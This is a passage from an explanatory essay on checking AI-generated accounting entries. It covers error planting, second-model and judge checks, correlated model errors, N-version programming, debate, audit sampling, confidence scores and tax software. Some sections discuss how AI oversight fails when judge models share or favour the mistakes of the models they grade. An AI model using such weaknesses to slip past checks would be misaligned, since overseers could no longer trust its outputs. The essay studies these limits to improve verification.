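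Planting errors gives much faster feedback. If a firm puts 20 known errors into a month's entries and the reviewers find 12, their detection rate is about 60%. If they also find 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, and 20 remain. The firm must then remove the planted errors the reviewers missed. Planting also keeps errors from becoming so rare that people stop expecting them. Aurigemma and Panko warn, from experience in software testing, that people tend to plant errors simpler than real ones, so the estimate of 20 remaining errors is likely to be too low unless the firm plants mistakes its model has actually made.

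The ability to review may also fade when people no longer do the work. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose software had long handled fixed assets, such as machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, employees found that they had lost the skill to do the job themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss. The study covers only one firm, and the software was not generative AI. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, set out two experiments to test whether automation has a quicker effect, making auditors less motivated and worsening their judgement in the next task.

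Catalini and colleagues worry that new staff may never learn the skill. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, reports that a PCAOB publication raised a similar concern that new auditors may struggle to learn how to challenge AI responses. The spreadsheet experiments suggest that experience improves error detection less than one might hope, but someone who has never had to choose between "vehicles" and "vehicle repairs" may not realise that there was a choice to check. A firm could have its juniors make some entries from the invoices before they see the model's version, which would give them practice and give the firm an independent second version of those entries.

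## Can a second AI model do the checking?

A second AI model can reread 1,000 invoices for very little money. The firm could show it each invoice with the first model's entry and ask whether the entry is right. AI researchers call a model used this way a judge, and its work is a form of reviewing. Or the firm could give the second model only the invoice, have it make its own entry, and use a deterministic program to compare the two entries. This is blind reperformance, because the second model isn't shown the first model's entry.

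With blind reperformance, a program reports an exact difference, such as "vehicles" against "vehicle repairs", and a person can settle it by reading the invoice. A judge model gives an opinion, which may itself need checking and may be biased by the first entry. But blind reperformance only works for answers that a program can compare. Two good memos about the same lease can have almost no sentences in common, so a firm that wants a model to check a memo will probably need a judge.

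### What a second reading is worth

Suppose each model gets 5% of invoices wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of invoices (5% of 5%), or two or three in 1,000. But if the second model is wrong on half of the invoices that the first got wrong, both are wrong on 2.5%, or 25 in 1,000. When both make the same wrong entry, the program detects no difference and the error stays in the ledger.

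The table assumes that two wrong entries always match, and that a person settles every disagreement correctly:

| Result for 1,000 invoices | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements for a person to settle | 95 | 50 |
| First model's 50 errors found | 47 or 48 | 25 |
| Errors left in the ledger | 2 or 3 | 25 |

The second model is useful even when it shares half the errors. It finds 25 errors, and a person has to read only 50 invoices. A person who compared all 1,000 entries with their invoices by eye might find 30 errors.

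Two models disagree less often when they share more errors. A firm that chooses its second model because it rarely disagrees with the first could easily end up with the worse checker.

Two models may also make different mistakes on the same invoice. If one reads the garage's 1,000 as 7,000 and the other as 4,000, the program will flag the invoice. So the number of errors the program misses depends on how often both models are wrong about the same invoice and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

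### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

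Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count both as wrong. Exam results are also a poor guide to how often two models misread the same invoice. An amount can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two models will rarely agree on a wrong one unless something causes it, such as a smudged 1 that looks like a 7. There are only a few wrong accounts where a model might plausibly record a clutch, so exam results are probably a better guide to mistakes in choosing accounts.

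Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of invoices. If they share half of their errors, this rises to 95%. An older measure of similarity, called error consistency, divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess:

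(95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5) ≈ 0.47

A score of 0 means the models' errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and 1 means the models always err on the same invoices. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. Among the 130 models it studied, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

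Better models can leave fewer errors even if they share more of their mistakes. If both models improve from 5% to 2% wrong, but the second now repeats 80% of the first's mistakes instead of half, the errors left in a ledger of 1,000 entries fall from 25 to 16. They would have fallen to 10 if the second model still repeated only half.

AI models that grade other models' work have the same weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for the graded models' accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

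Kim and colleagues suggest that AI judges make errors because they rely on their own answers. A judge that does this will approve any mistake it would have made itself and reject correct answers to questions it gets wrong. A firm that uses a cheap model to judge a better one may therefore send many correct entries to a person.

### Programmers also make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

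Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million cases. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 cases if the programs had failed independently.

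Knight and Leveson had told the students not to discuss the work, but programs from both universities failed on the same cases. Some students had made the same geometry mistake. To test whether three points lie on a line, they checked only for an angle of zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Two bookkeepers who have never met could likewise both forget that the firm must account for VAT on services from abroad.

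Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. But the main result has held up well. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further cases, two or more of these 48 failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The failures overlapped even though the programs came from several companies' models and used three programming languages. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern on 224 other programming problems, where using different models helped only partly.

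Voting still worked quite well. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131.

They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. This suggests that a firm should clarify its accounting policies before it pays for a third model. If the policy doesn't explain how to treat a more powerful replacement engine, several models can make the same wrong guess. Giving the models different inputs may also help. If one reads the scanned invoice and the other reads the supplier's electronic file, a smudge on the scan can mislead only the first.

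A firm can measure how many mistakes the two models share by using old invoices whose entries have already been corrected. It gives the second model those invoices and counts how many of the first model's mistakes the second model repeats. Planting errors in the entries, which is a good test of human reviewers, doesn't work here because the second model reads only the invoices. If the firm changes a correct entry from 1,200 to 1,700, the second model still reads 1,200 from the invoice, and the comparison exposes the planted error. The check would therefore find nearly all the planted errors, even if the two models shared many real mistakes.

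### Can a model tell whether accounts are consistent?

A second model checking the work often has only the finished accounts. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can find errors from these alone. The test used figures from the annual filings of 43 large US companies, with errors planted by changing one figure at a time by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes made a total wrong, some made profit or cash differ between two statements, and others made the figures inconsistent with the previous year's.

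Fourteen models checked the same 105 sets of accounts, 43 of them correct and 62 with a planted error. Their instructions included a list of relationships to check. The table shows five of the models and a program with fixed rules:

| Checker | Planted errors found | Correct accounts flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
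| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, and seven of those flagged every account. A checker that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless, because someone still has to check all the accounts.

The models' arithmetic was usually fine. Panda went through GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless differences between the figures. The accounts in the test showed only the main lines. Cisco's listed short-term assets, for example, added up to 18.2 billion dollars, while the stated total was 35.0 billion because it included assets that the test left out. GPT-4.1 treated the gap as an error.

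The instructions may have encouraged this, since some of the checks they listed treated the visible lines as complete. Panda wrote another version that warns about missing lines but did not compare the models on it. The false-alarm rates for these models therefore come from one set of instructions, and better instructions might reduce them a lot.

The fixed rules had a similar problem. The program in the table checked 15 relationships. When Panda extended it to 30, the program found every planted error but also flagged all the correct accounts. A firm checking its own books can avoid much of this problem because it has the missing lines and can give them to the checker.

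Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also overstates how well it checks accounts. Raising 532 million by 0.5% gives 534.66 million, which stands out among whole numbers, so a reader could spot it without adding anything up. When Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still without false alarms. But the test included only 43 correct sets of accounts, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. At that rate, if 5% of a firm's accounts were wrong, about two-thirds of the model's warnings would be false.

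Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version, flagged every set of accounts. A firm that relies on a model as a checker should retest it after each update, including on accounts known to be correct.

### Grading with the answer at hand

Checking is easier when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 172 finance and accounting jobs based on real spreadsheets and emails, many from the energy company Enron. People decided whether each result was acceptable, and so did GPT-5-mini, a small model that was given a reference solution. GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 82% of GPT 5.1 Pro's results and 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

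People rejected three-quarters of Claude's results, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 75% of the time. That makes the 90% agreement rate less impressive. GPT-5-mini accepted 50 of Claude's results, and people rejected about 12 of those. If a firm had used all 50, about a quarter would have been wrong.

A judge like this is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to use a particular spreadsheet. It accepted 42% of GPT 5.1 Pro's results, close to the 38% that people accepted, partly because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out. People also made mistakes, and the judge sometimes detected that a model had replaced a formula with a fixed number, which is hard to spot because the cell looks the same on screen.

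The most likely explanation for these results is that models verify work much better when they have something reliable to compare it with. In *Finch*, a small model that had the solution was fairly good at grading work that much stronger models usually got wrong. In Panda's test, most models could not recognise correct accounts when they had only the accounts. In the experiment with AI-written drafts, the AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure whose source line it looked up. This explanation is tentative, since the tests used different models and tasks. The two 2026 tests also don't directly measure the gap between models' ability to produce accounts and their ability to verify them, because neither gave the same models both jobs on the same accounts.

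### Finding the entry behind a disagreement

Suppose two models each record the month's 1,000 invoices. One calculates that the firm owes its suppliers 640,000, and the other calculates 647,200. The firm can find an entry where the two records differ without comparing every entry.

It first compares the subtotals for invoices 1 to 500. If these match, the difference must be in invoices 501 to 1,000, so it compares the subtotals for 501 to 750. If these differ, it compares the subtotals for 501 to 625, and so on. Each comparison roughly halves the number of invoices left, so ten comparisons narrow 1,000 invoices down to one. A person then reads that invoice and finds that the garage charged 1,200, which one model recorded as 8,400.

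The firm repeats the search after each correction until the totals match. But if the differences offset each other, the totals match from the start, so the firm never starts searching.

When both sets of entries are on the same computer, halving is unnecessary because a program can compare all 1,000 pairs almost instantly. It will also find differences that cancel out. Either way, the person saves time by reading only the disputed invoices. Halving is more useful when comparing everything takes a lot of computation, as in a calculation with billions of steps.

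In 2011 the computer scientists Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum used this idea in a practical system for "refereed delegation of computation". A customer gives the same calculation to two cloud companies and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the customer asks each for a short fingerprint of its computer's memory halfway through. The customer keeps halving the part of the calculation where the two diverged until it finds a single step that both started with the same memory but finished with different memory. It carries out that step itself to see who is wrong. For a calculation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons.

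The method needs much less extra computation than a cryptographic proof, but it requires at least one company to be honest and the calculation to give identical results every time. If a language model's output varied between runs, two honest companies using it could end up in a dispute.

### Letting the models argue

AI debate extends the idea to questions that a computer can't settle by carrying out a step. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each can attack the other's claims, and a person decides who is right. The argument is meant to narrow to a point small enough for the person to check.

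For example, one model might argue that the clutch belongs under "vehicles" because it will last for years. The other could reply that the firm's policy treats replacement parts as repairs unless they improve the van. The person then needs to read only one sentence of the policy and one line of the invoice.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 using questions about stories the judges could not read. The debating models could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotes were genuine. Human judges got 88% of the questions right after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and possible answers. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges. Debate again helped when the judges couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when they had the same information as the debaters. A bookkeeper who has the invoice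 is closer to the second case, so debate may help her less.

If the person only chooses between the two models' answers, the entry will be correct only if one of the models is right. When one model reads the 1,000 on the garage's invoice as 7,000 and the other reads it as 4,000, either choice leaves a wrong entry. A firm can avoid this by having the person read the invoice and write the correct amount.

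Errors that both models make are harder to deal with because they leave nothing to debate. If both models book the clutch under "vehicles", for example, every subtotal matches.

Some disagreements also can't be narrowed down to one mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which one side makes a long argument containing a flaw that the other side can't find. Accounting estimates can have a similar problem. Suppose two models estimate how much money a firm's 1,000 customers will fail to pay, and one total is twice the other. Halving the list may only reveal small differences for hundreds of customers, each reasonable on its own.

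## When is checking a sample enough?

When two models make the same mistake, comparing their entries won't reveal it. But a bookkeeper can estimate how many such mistakes remain by redoing a random sample of the entries from their invoices. If each entry takes her three minutes, redoing a sample of 100 would take five hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

Checking a sample also lets her correct far fewer mistakes than redoing everything would. If she redoes 100 of 1,000 entries and finds five wrong, she can estimate that about 45 of the other 900 are wrong too, but she doesn't know which ones. The estimate can help her decide whether to accept the batch or check it further.

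### What a clean sample proves

Suppose every entry in her sample is right. If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean entries, the bookkeeper can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because at any higher rate she would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors.

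The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the ledger. If it is a large part, she can manage with fewer entries, because there are fewer left that could be wrong. The table shows roughly how many she must redo, and find right, to have 95% confidence:

| Error rate to support | Very large ledger | 10,000 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 290 | 260 |
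| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,600 | 950 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a ledger of 10,000 entries has ten wrong ones. A random sample of 2,600 has a 74% chance of missing any particular entry, but only about a 5% chance of missing all ten. In a ledger of 1,000 entries, the same rate means a single wrong entry, and a checker has to redo 950 entries to have a 95% chance of including it. Sampling therefore works well for ruling out a high error rate, but showing that a small ledger has no errors requires redoing nearly all of it.

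In the earlier example, a ten-minute check of every item was worthwhile only if the error rate was above about 2%. A sample of about 150 entries with no errors is enough to support a rate below 2%, so a firm could use such a sample to decide whether to check everything.

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 will be error-free only 22% of the time. With one error in the sample, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bookkeeper needs about 470 entries to support a rate below 1%. These formulas assume that she chose the sample size in advance, so they don't hold if she keeps adding entries until the result looks acceptable. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) develops limits on the misstated share of a ledger's value that remain valid after each item is checked, so an auditor can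 stop as soon as they are narrow enough.

### Sampling by value

An auditor who only needs to know whether a total is roughly right can often check far fewer records. Monetary-unit sampling treats every unit of currency in the ledger as a separate item, so an invoice for 8,400 is seven times as likely to enter the sample as one for 1,200.

Suppose a company's books say that its customers owe it 10 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of up to 200,000, or 2%. She expects to find no errors. If 2% of the recorded money were not really owed, the rule of three says that 150 random units would have only about a 5% chance of missing all of it:

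3 × 10,000,000 / 200,000 = 150

To choose the units, she divides 10 million by 150, which gives 66,667. She picks a random starting point in the first 66,667 units, takes every 66,667th unit after that, and examines the invoices that contain them. An invoice for 66,667 or more is certain to be in the sample, while one for 1,200 has a 1.8% chance.

The method still works if invoices are only partly wrong. If each wrong invoice shows twice the true amount, an overstatement of 200,000 comes from invoices recorded at 400,000 in total, so the sample is more likely to include one of them than if the invoices were entirely false.

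Monetary unit sampling is much worse at finding understatements than overstatements. If a model records an invoice for 8,400 as 1,200, the chance of selecting it falls from 12.6% to 1.8%, and an invoice recorded as zero can't be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, recommends the method for data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements, and no items worth zero.

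An auditor who expects some errors also needs a larger sample. In HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, the auditor can tolerate a misstatement of 3% and expects 1%, which requires 219 items. If the auditor expected no errors, the rule of three would give 100. The US government still uses monetary unit sampling, and the Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) includes example documentation for it.

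### A correct total can contain wrong records

If the 10 million consists of 10,000 invoices, the auditor needs to check 150 items to support the claim that the total is not overstated by 200,000 or more. To support the claim that fewer than ten of the invoices are wrong, the auditor needs to check 2,600.

The first claim could be true even if 150 invoices for 1,200 each were entirely false, because together they come to only 180,000. It could also be true despite any number of errors that cancel out. For example, if a model credits one customer's payments to another, the total debt is right but both customers' balances are wrong.

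A lender deciding whether the company can repay a loan usually needs only the first claim. But some records have to be right individually, because somebody relies on one of them alone:

- An employee receives the amount on her own payslip, so a correct total for the whole payroll doesn't help her if she is underpaid.
- An accounting firm may prepare tax returns for 1,000 clients, and an overstatement on one client's return can't make up for an understatement on another's.
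- A customer with a wrong balance may get a reminder for an invoice she has already paid.

A sample can measure how often the model is wrong but can't protect people whose records are outside it. If 1% of 500 monthly payslips are wrong, five people get the wrong pay each month, even if the firm considers 1% a good result. The firm needs a check that covers every payslip, such as recalculating pay from the recorded hours and contract rate. It can then redo a sample to find errors that check misses, such as a rate the model copied wrongly from the contract.

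The firm will also learn of some errors from complaints, but these are not a random sample. Employees are probably much more likely to report being underpaid than overpaid.

### Why a clean sample can mislead

**A sample of ledger entries can't reveal an invoice that the model failed to record.** The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires auditors looking for omissions to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. A bookkeeper can draw 300 invoices at random and look for each in the ledger. If she finds them all, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the invoices are missing from the ledger. She can start from later bank payments to find purchases whose invoices never arrived, and from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. She still needs to sample ledger entries as well, because starting from the invoices won't reveal an entry that has no invoice.

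**Errors come in clusters.** A model may read almost every invoice correctly but misread every invoice from one supplier because of its layout. If the bookkeeper chooses invoices at random, the rule of three still holds for the ledger as a whole, but the result may not hold for each supplier. If the supplier with the difficult layout sends three of the month's 1,000 invoices, a random sample of 300 has a 34% chance of including none of them.

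Clustering is a bigger problem if she takes all 300 invoices from only ten suppliers because their files are easy to find. If the model either always reads a given supplier's layout correctly or always misreads it, the 300 invoices give her only ten observations. Even if she chose the ten suppliers at random, the model could misread the layouts of as many as 26% of all suppliers.

She can fix this by grouping the invoices by layout and checking some from each group. This can take less work than checking a larger random sample, because one or two invoices are enough to reveal a mistake that the model makes every time it processes that layout. When she finds an error, she should also look for it in similar invoices, including those outside the sample.

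A clean sample from March is poor evidence about April if the software vendor updated the model in between. Suppose the firm checks ten entries a week, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. The firm will need about six weeks to have a 95% chance of finding even one error, and by then the ledger will contain about 70 wrong entries. If the firm keeps 60 old invoices with correct entries, it can test the new version on them and have about the same chance of finding an error before using it. The firm still needs the weekly sample, because testing on old invoices can't detect problems with a new supplier's invoices or a new layout.

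**The checker misses errors in the sample.** If she finds only 60% of the errors in the entries she checks, 300 apparently clean entries support an error rate below about 1.7%, not 1%. In general, the limit for n apparently clean entries is 3/n divided by her detection rate, so at 60% she needs 500 such entries to support a rate below 1%. The firm can estimate her detection rate by planting errors, or raise it by having her make each entry from the invoice before she sees the model's version. The PCAOB warns that an auditor who fails to recognise errors in documents could miss them even after examining every item.

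### Are better models harder to audit?

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that AI systems become harder to audit as their errors become rarer. The rule of three is a simple case, since supporting a claim of an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many error-free entries. But Wang's main theorem is about calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If entries given 95% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the gap at that confidence level is 5 percentage points.

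Suppose an auditor has the correct answers for m outputs of a model whose error rate is ε. Let L limit how sharply the gap can change as the confidence score changes. The theorem says that, in the worst case, even the best method's error in estimating calibration will be of the order of

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang proves that grouping outputs by confidence achieves this rate, and that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

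Uncertainty shrinks with the cube root of the number of outputs, so an auditor needs eight times as many outputs to halve it, compared with four times as many for an ordinary error rate. She needs more because she has to estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at different levels of confidence. If she groups outputs into wide ranges of confidence, overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another, but if the ranges are narrow, each contains too few outputs for a reliable estimate.

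The formula gives a smaller uncertainty when ε is smaller, so a better model is no harder to audit to a fixed precision. It is harder to audit only if the auditor wants the uncertainty to shrink along with the error rate. The number of outputs she must check is then proportional to 1/ε², so a model with a tenth of the errors requires a hundred times as many checks.

The theorem depends on three assumptions, which fit a ledger only partly:

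- The outputs are independent, and the auditor knows the right answers. Invoices from one supplier are not independent, although choosing them at random helps. The right answer for a ledger entry also takes a person several minutes to produce, and she may get it wrong.
- The gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually as the score changes. This can fail if the model gives one supplier's invoices a score of 99% and misreads all of them, while it reads most invoices with a score of 98% correctly. Such jumps make calibration even harder to measure.
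- Many of the scores lie near the model's true accuracy. Wang's own data fit this awkwardly. One model was right on 84% of the questions in a large multiple-choice test, but its confidence was above 99% on 77% of them.

More importantly, a firm usually wants to know how many entries are wrong. That is an ordinary error rate, and there is no reason to expect the cube root to apply to it. On that multiple-choice test, which has 14,042 questions, Wang's formula gives an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points for calibration error, compared with 0.6 for accuracy. The 2.5 figure is rough because the calculation sets an unknown constant in the theorem to 1.

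Wang also proves that, without correct answers, no method can measure calibration reliably in the worst case, even if it uses another AI model as a judge. This supports redoing at least some entries by hand. Cross-checks can still help, because the proof covers only evidence that comes from models, and a bank statement is outside evidence about the right answer.

### Sending doubtful entries to a person

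Calibration matters more when a firm uses confidence scores to decide which entries a person checks. In the earlier example, having a person check the fifth of tasks with the lowest confidence scores worked nearly as well as checking everything, but only if that fifth contained most of the errors.

A firm can use such scores without knowing the calibration error at every level. It could accept every entry with a score above 95%, redo a random sample of the accepted entries, and apply the rule of three. If all 300 entries in a sample are correct, probably fewer than 1% of the accepted entries are wrong, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. But most correct entries still have to score higher than most wrong ones, or the firm won't find a useful cut-off.

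On current evidence, the confidence scores that models give their own answers are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC tested two recent models on three public collections of business documents (*Perception, Layout, and Validation*, 2026). When one right and one wrong value were picked at random, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one only 55% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model the same question five times and measuring how often its answers matched worked no better, because many of its errors were the same every time.

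Jin and colleagues built a better score from several kinds of evidence. It considers whether the text is legible, whether the value is where similar documents usually have it, whether it passes simple rules, and whether a second model reads the same value. They then chose a cut-off to keep the share of wrong values among the accepted ones below a target. The table shows how many values each score could accept, using the better of the two models for stated confidence:

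| Documents | Stated confidence, at most 5% wrong | Combined score, at most 5% wrong | Stated confidence, at most 10% wrong | Combined score, at most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.3% | 28.1% | 1.6% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 1.4% | 68.4% | 7.0% | 72.3% |
| Advertising orders | 1.5% | 41.3% | 2.9% | 70.8% |

The combined score is a large improvement, but 5% is still a high error rate for accounting. If a firm applied the real-invoice result to the 3,000 amounts on its 1,000 invoices, it would accept about 840 amounts, and up to 42 of those could be wrong. A person would have to check the other 2,160. The models got only about half the real-invoice values right by the study's scoring, so a firm with a more accurate model could probably accept many more amounts.

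The study also can't show that the method would work at the much lower error rates payroll might need. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted values with no errors. The study had roughly 5,100 values from real invoices, and 28% of those is only about 1,400.

Kumar (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Logprobs* with an older model, GPT-4o. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words and its stated confidence were both weak guides to whether it had read an invoice correctly. A score that combined the word probabilities with image quality and a second, differently worded reading of the document was a much better guide.

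Kumar's most impressive figure can't be right as described. He reports that after the least certain 20% of values were sent to a person, 99.1% of the rest were right. Only about 73% of all the values were right initially, so even if the confidence scores ranked them perfectly, at most 92% of the rest could be right (73/80). The abstract gives the same 99.1% for the "top confidence band", which may be a much smaller group.

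Kumar also adjusted the scores using checked examples, which reduced the average calibration error from 20 percentage points to about 3. Wang's formula suggests an uncertainty of around 10 points for a test of only 267 values, so the improvement is probably real but the figure of 3 is unreliable. On shop receipts, the original scores still separated right values from wrong ones fairly well, but their calibration error was 24 points until Kumar adjusted them using checked receipts. A firm should therefore expect to check new examples whenever it starts using the scores on a different kind of document.

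Both studies tested whether models copied values correctly from a page. They are much weaker evidence about whether models choose the right account. The word "vehicles" may not appear on the garage's invoice, and a clear image of the invoice doesn't determine whether "vehicles" is the right account for a clutch.

The bookkeeper also has to sample the entries the score accepts, because if she checks only the doubtful ones, she will miss every error the model made confidently. Suppose the score accepts 800 of the month's 1,000 entries. She could redo the 200 doubtful ones and a random 250 of the rest, which would take about 22 hours instead of 50. If all 250 are right, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted entries are wrong.

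## When should a deterministic program do the whole task?

Even with useful confidence scores, the bookkeeper in the last example spends 22 hours a month checking entries. If a firm can write down the rules for a task, it can give the task to a deterministic program instead. Someone then has to verify the program thoroughly only once, because it will apply the same rules to every later input, whereas a model's outputs need checking every time.

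Payroll is a good example. A payroll program multiplies an employee's hours by her contract rate and deducts tax according to published rules. Suppose it takes V minutes to verify the program, and c minutes per payslip to check the inputs, since even a correct program will give a wrong answer if the hours are wrong. If a model produces the payslips instead, someone spends C minutes checking each one. For n payslips, the program takes V + cn minutes of checking and the model takes Cn, so the program takes less once

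n > V / (C − c)

If V is 2,400 minutes (40 hours), C is 10 and c is 1, the program saves time overall after 2,400/9, or about 267, payslips. A company with 500 employees reaches that number in the first month, but one with ten employees needs more than two years, and tax rates will probably have changed by then.

A more accurate model changes this result only if the company responds by checking less. Checking less is risky for payslips because each employee relies on her own payslip.

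Small companies usually buy payroll software because the seller can spread the cost of verifying it over all its customers. *TaxLab*, from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, gives an idea of how much work verification can take. It contains 3,142 rules for US income tax, and an accountant validated every one against an official source. At ten minutes a rule, that would take more than 500 hours. If the program again saved nine minutes per case, it would have to process about 3,500 tax returns to save as much time as validation would take. That is a lot of returns for one accountant but very few for a national software company.

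### Models against tax software

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could replace such software. It gave models all the information needed for 51 invented US federal tax returns, so the models only had to calculate. Bock and colleagues verified the expected answers using tax software made by their employer, Column Tax. A return counted as correct only if every evaluated line matched the expected answer exactly.

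The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns right. It got 81% of the individual lines right, but a mistake on one line often causes errors in later lines that depend on it. When Bock and colleagues allowed differences of up to 5 dollars per line, the share of returns it got right rose to 52%.

Many of the small differences arose because the models calculated the tax from the published rates instead of looking it up in the required table. In one example, Claude Opus 4 applied the rates to a taxable income of 26,000 dollars, 10% on the first 16,550 and 12% on the remaining 9,450, and got 2,789. But for incomes below 100,000, the official instructions require a printed table, which gives 2,792 for every income from 26,000 up to 26,050, because it uses the tax on the middle of the range, 26,025. A programmer has to learn this rule only once, while the models kept making the mistake.

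Tax software stores each line of a return as a formula. One line adds up the wages from all the taxpayer's employers, with a few adjustments, and later lines use the result. A single input, such as whether the taxpayer is married, can affect thousands of calculations. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to turn all the written rules into correct formulas. According to Bock and colleagues, companies have built only about a dozen of these systems for US taxes.

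Newer models still make many mistakes when they calculate returns directly. On a version of the test for the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026, *Law And Order*). The models may not have known some of the 2025 rules, which were new, so the small improvement over the first results may understate their progress. With web search, GPT-6 got 66% right and Opus 5.5 got 64%.

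Models score higher when each amount is graded separately. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) compares 46 models with a deterministic calculator on taxes and benefits for 100 US households. On 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol led with an exact-match score of 95.0%. Scores also depend on the settings used to call the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 84% with a setting that stopped it from reasoning before it answered, and 90% without it.

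Even 95% accuracy would be poor for payroll software, and errors can be much larger than a few dollars. Futurism's *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly* describes a New York Times test in which four chatbots were off by more than $2,000 on average when calculating the tax owed. They did better when the testers told them where each piece of information belonged on the forms, but people buy tax software largely because they don't know this.

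### Why the same question can get different answers

Bock and colleagues ran each test four times and found that models often got a return right in one run and wrong in another. This can happen even at temperature zero.

This happens because a computer rounds the numbers inside a model as it adds them, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, if a computer rounds each result to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 becomes 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

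The answer a bookkeeper gets from a commercial AI service can depend on how busy the service is. The service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers. The effect is tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

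Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. Thinking Machines also showed that engineers can prevent this by making the calculations produce the same results for every batch size.

In Khatchadourian and Franco's own tests, the amount of variation depended on the task as well as the model. The table shows how often three mid-sized and large models repeated the same text at temperature zero:

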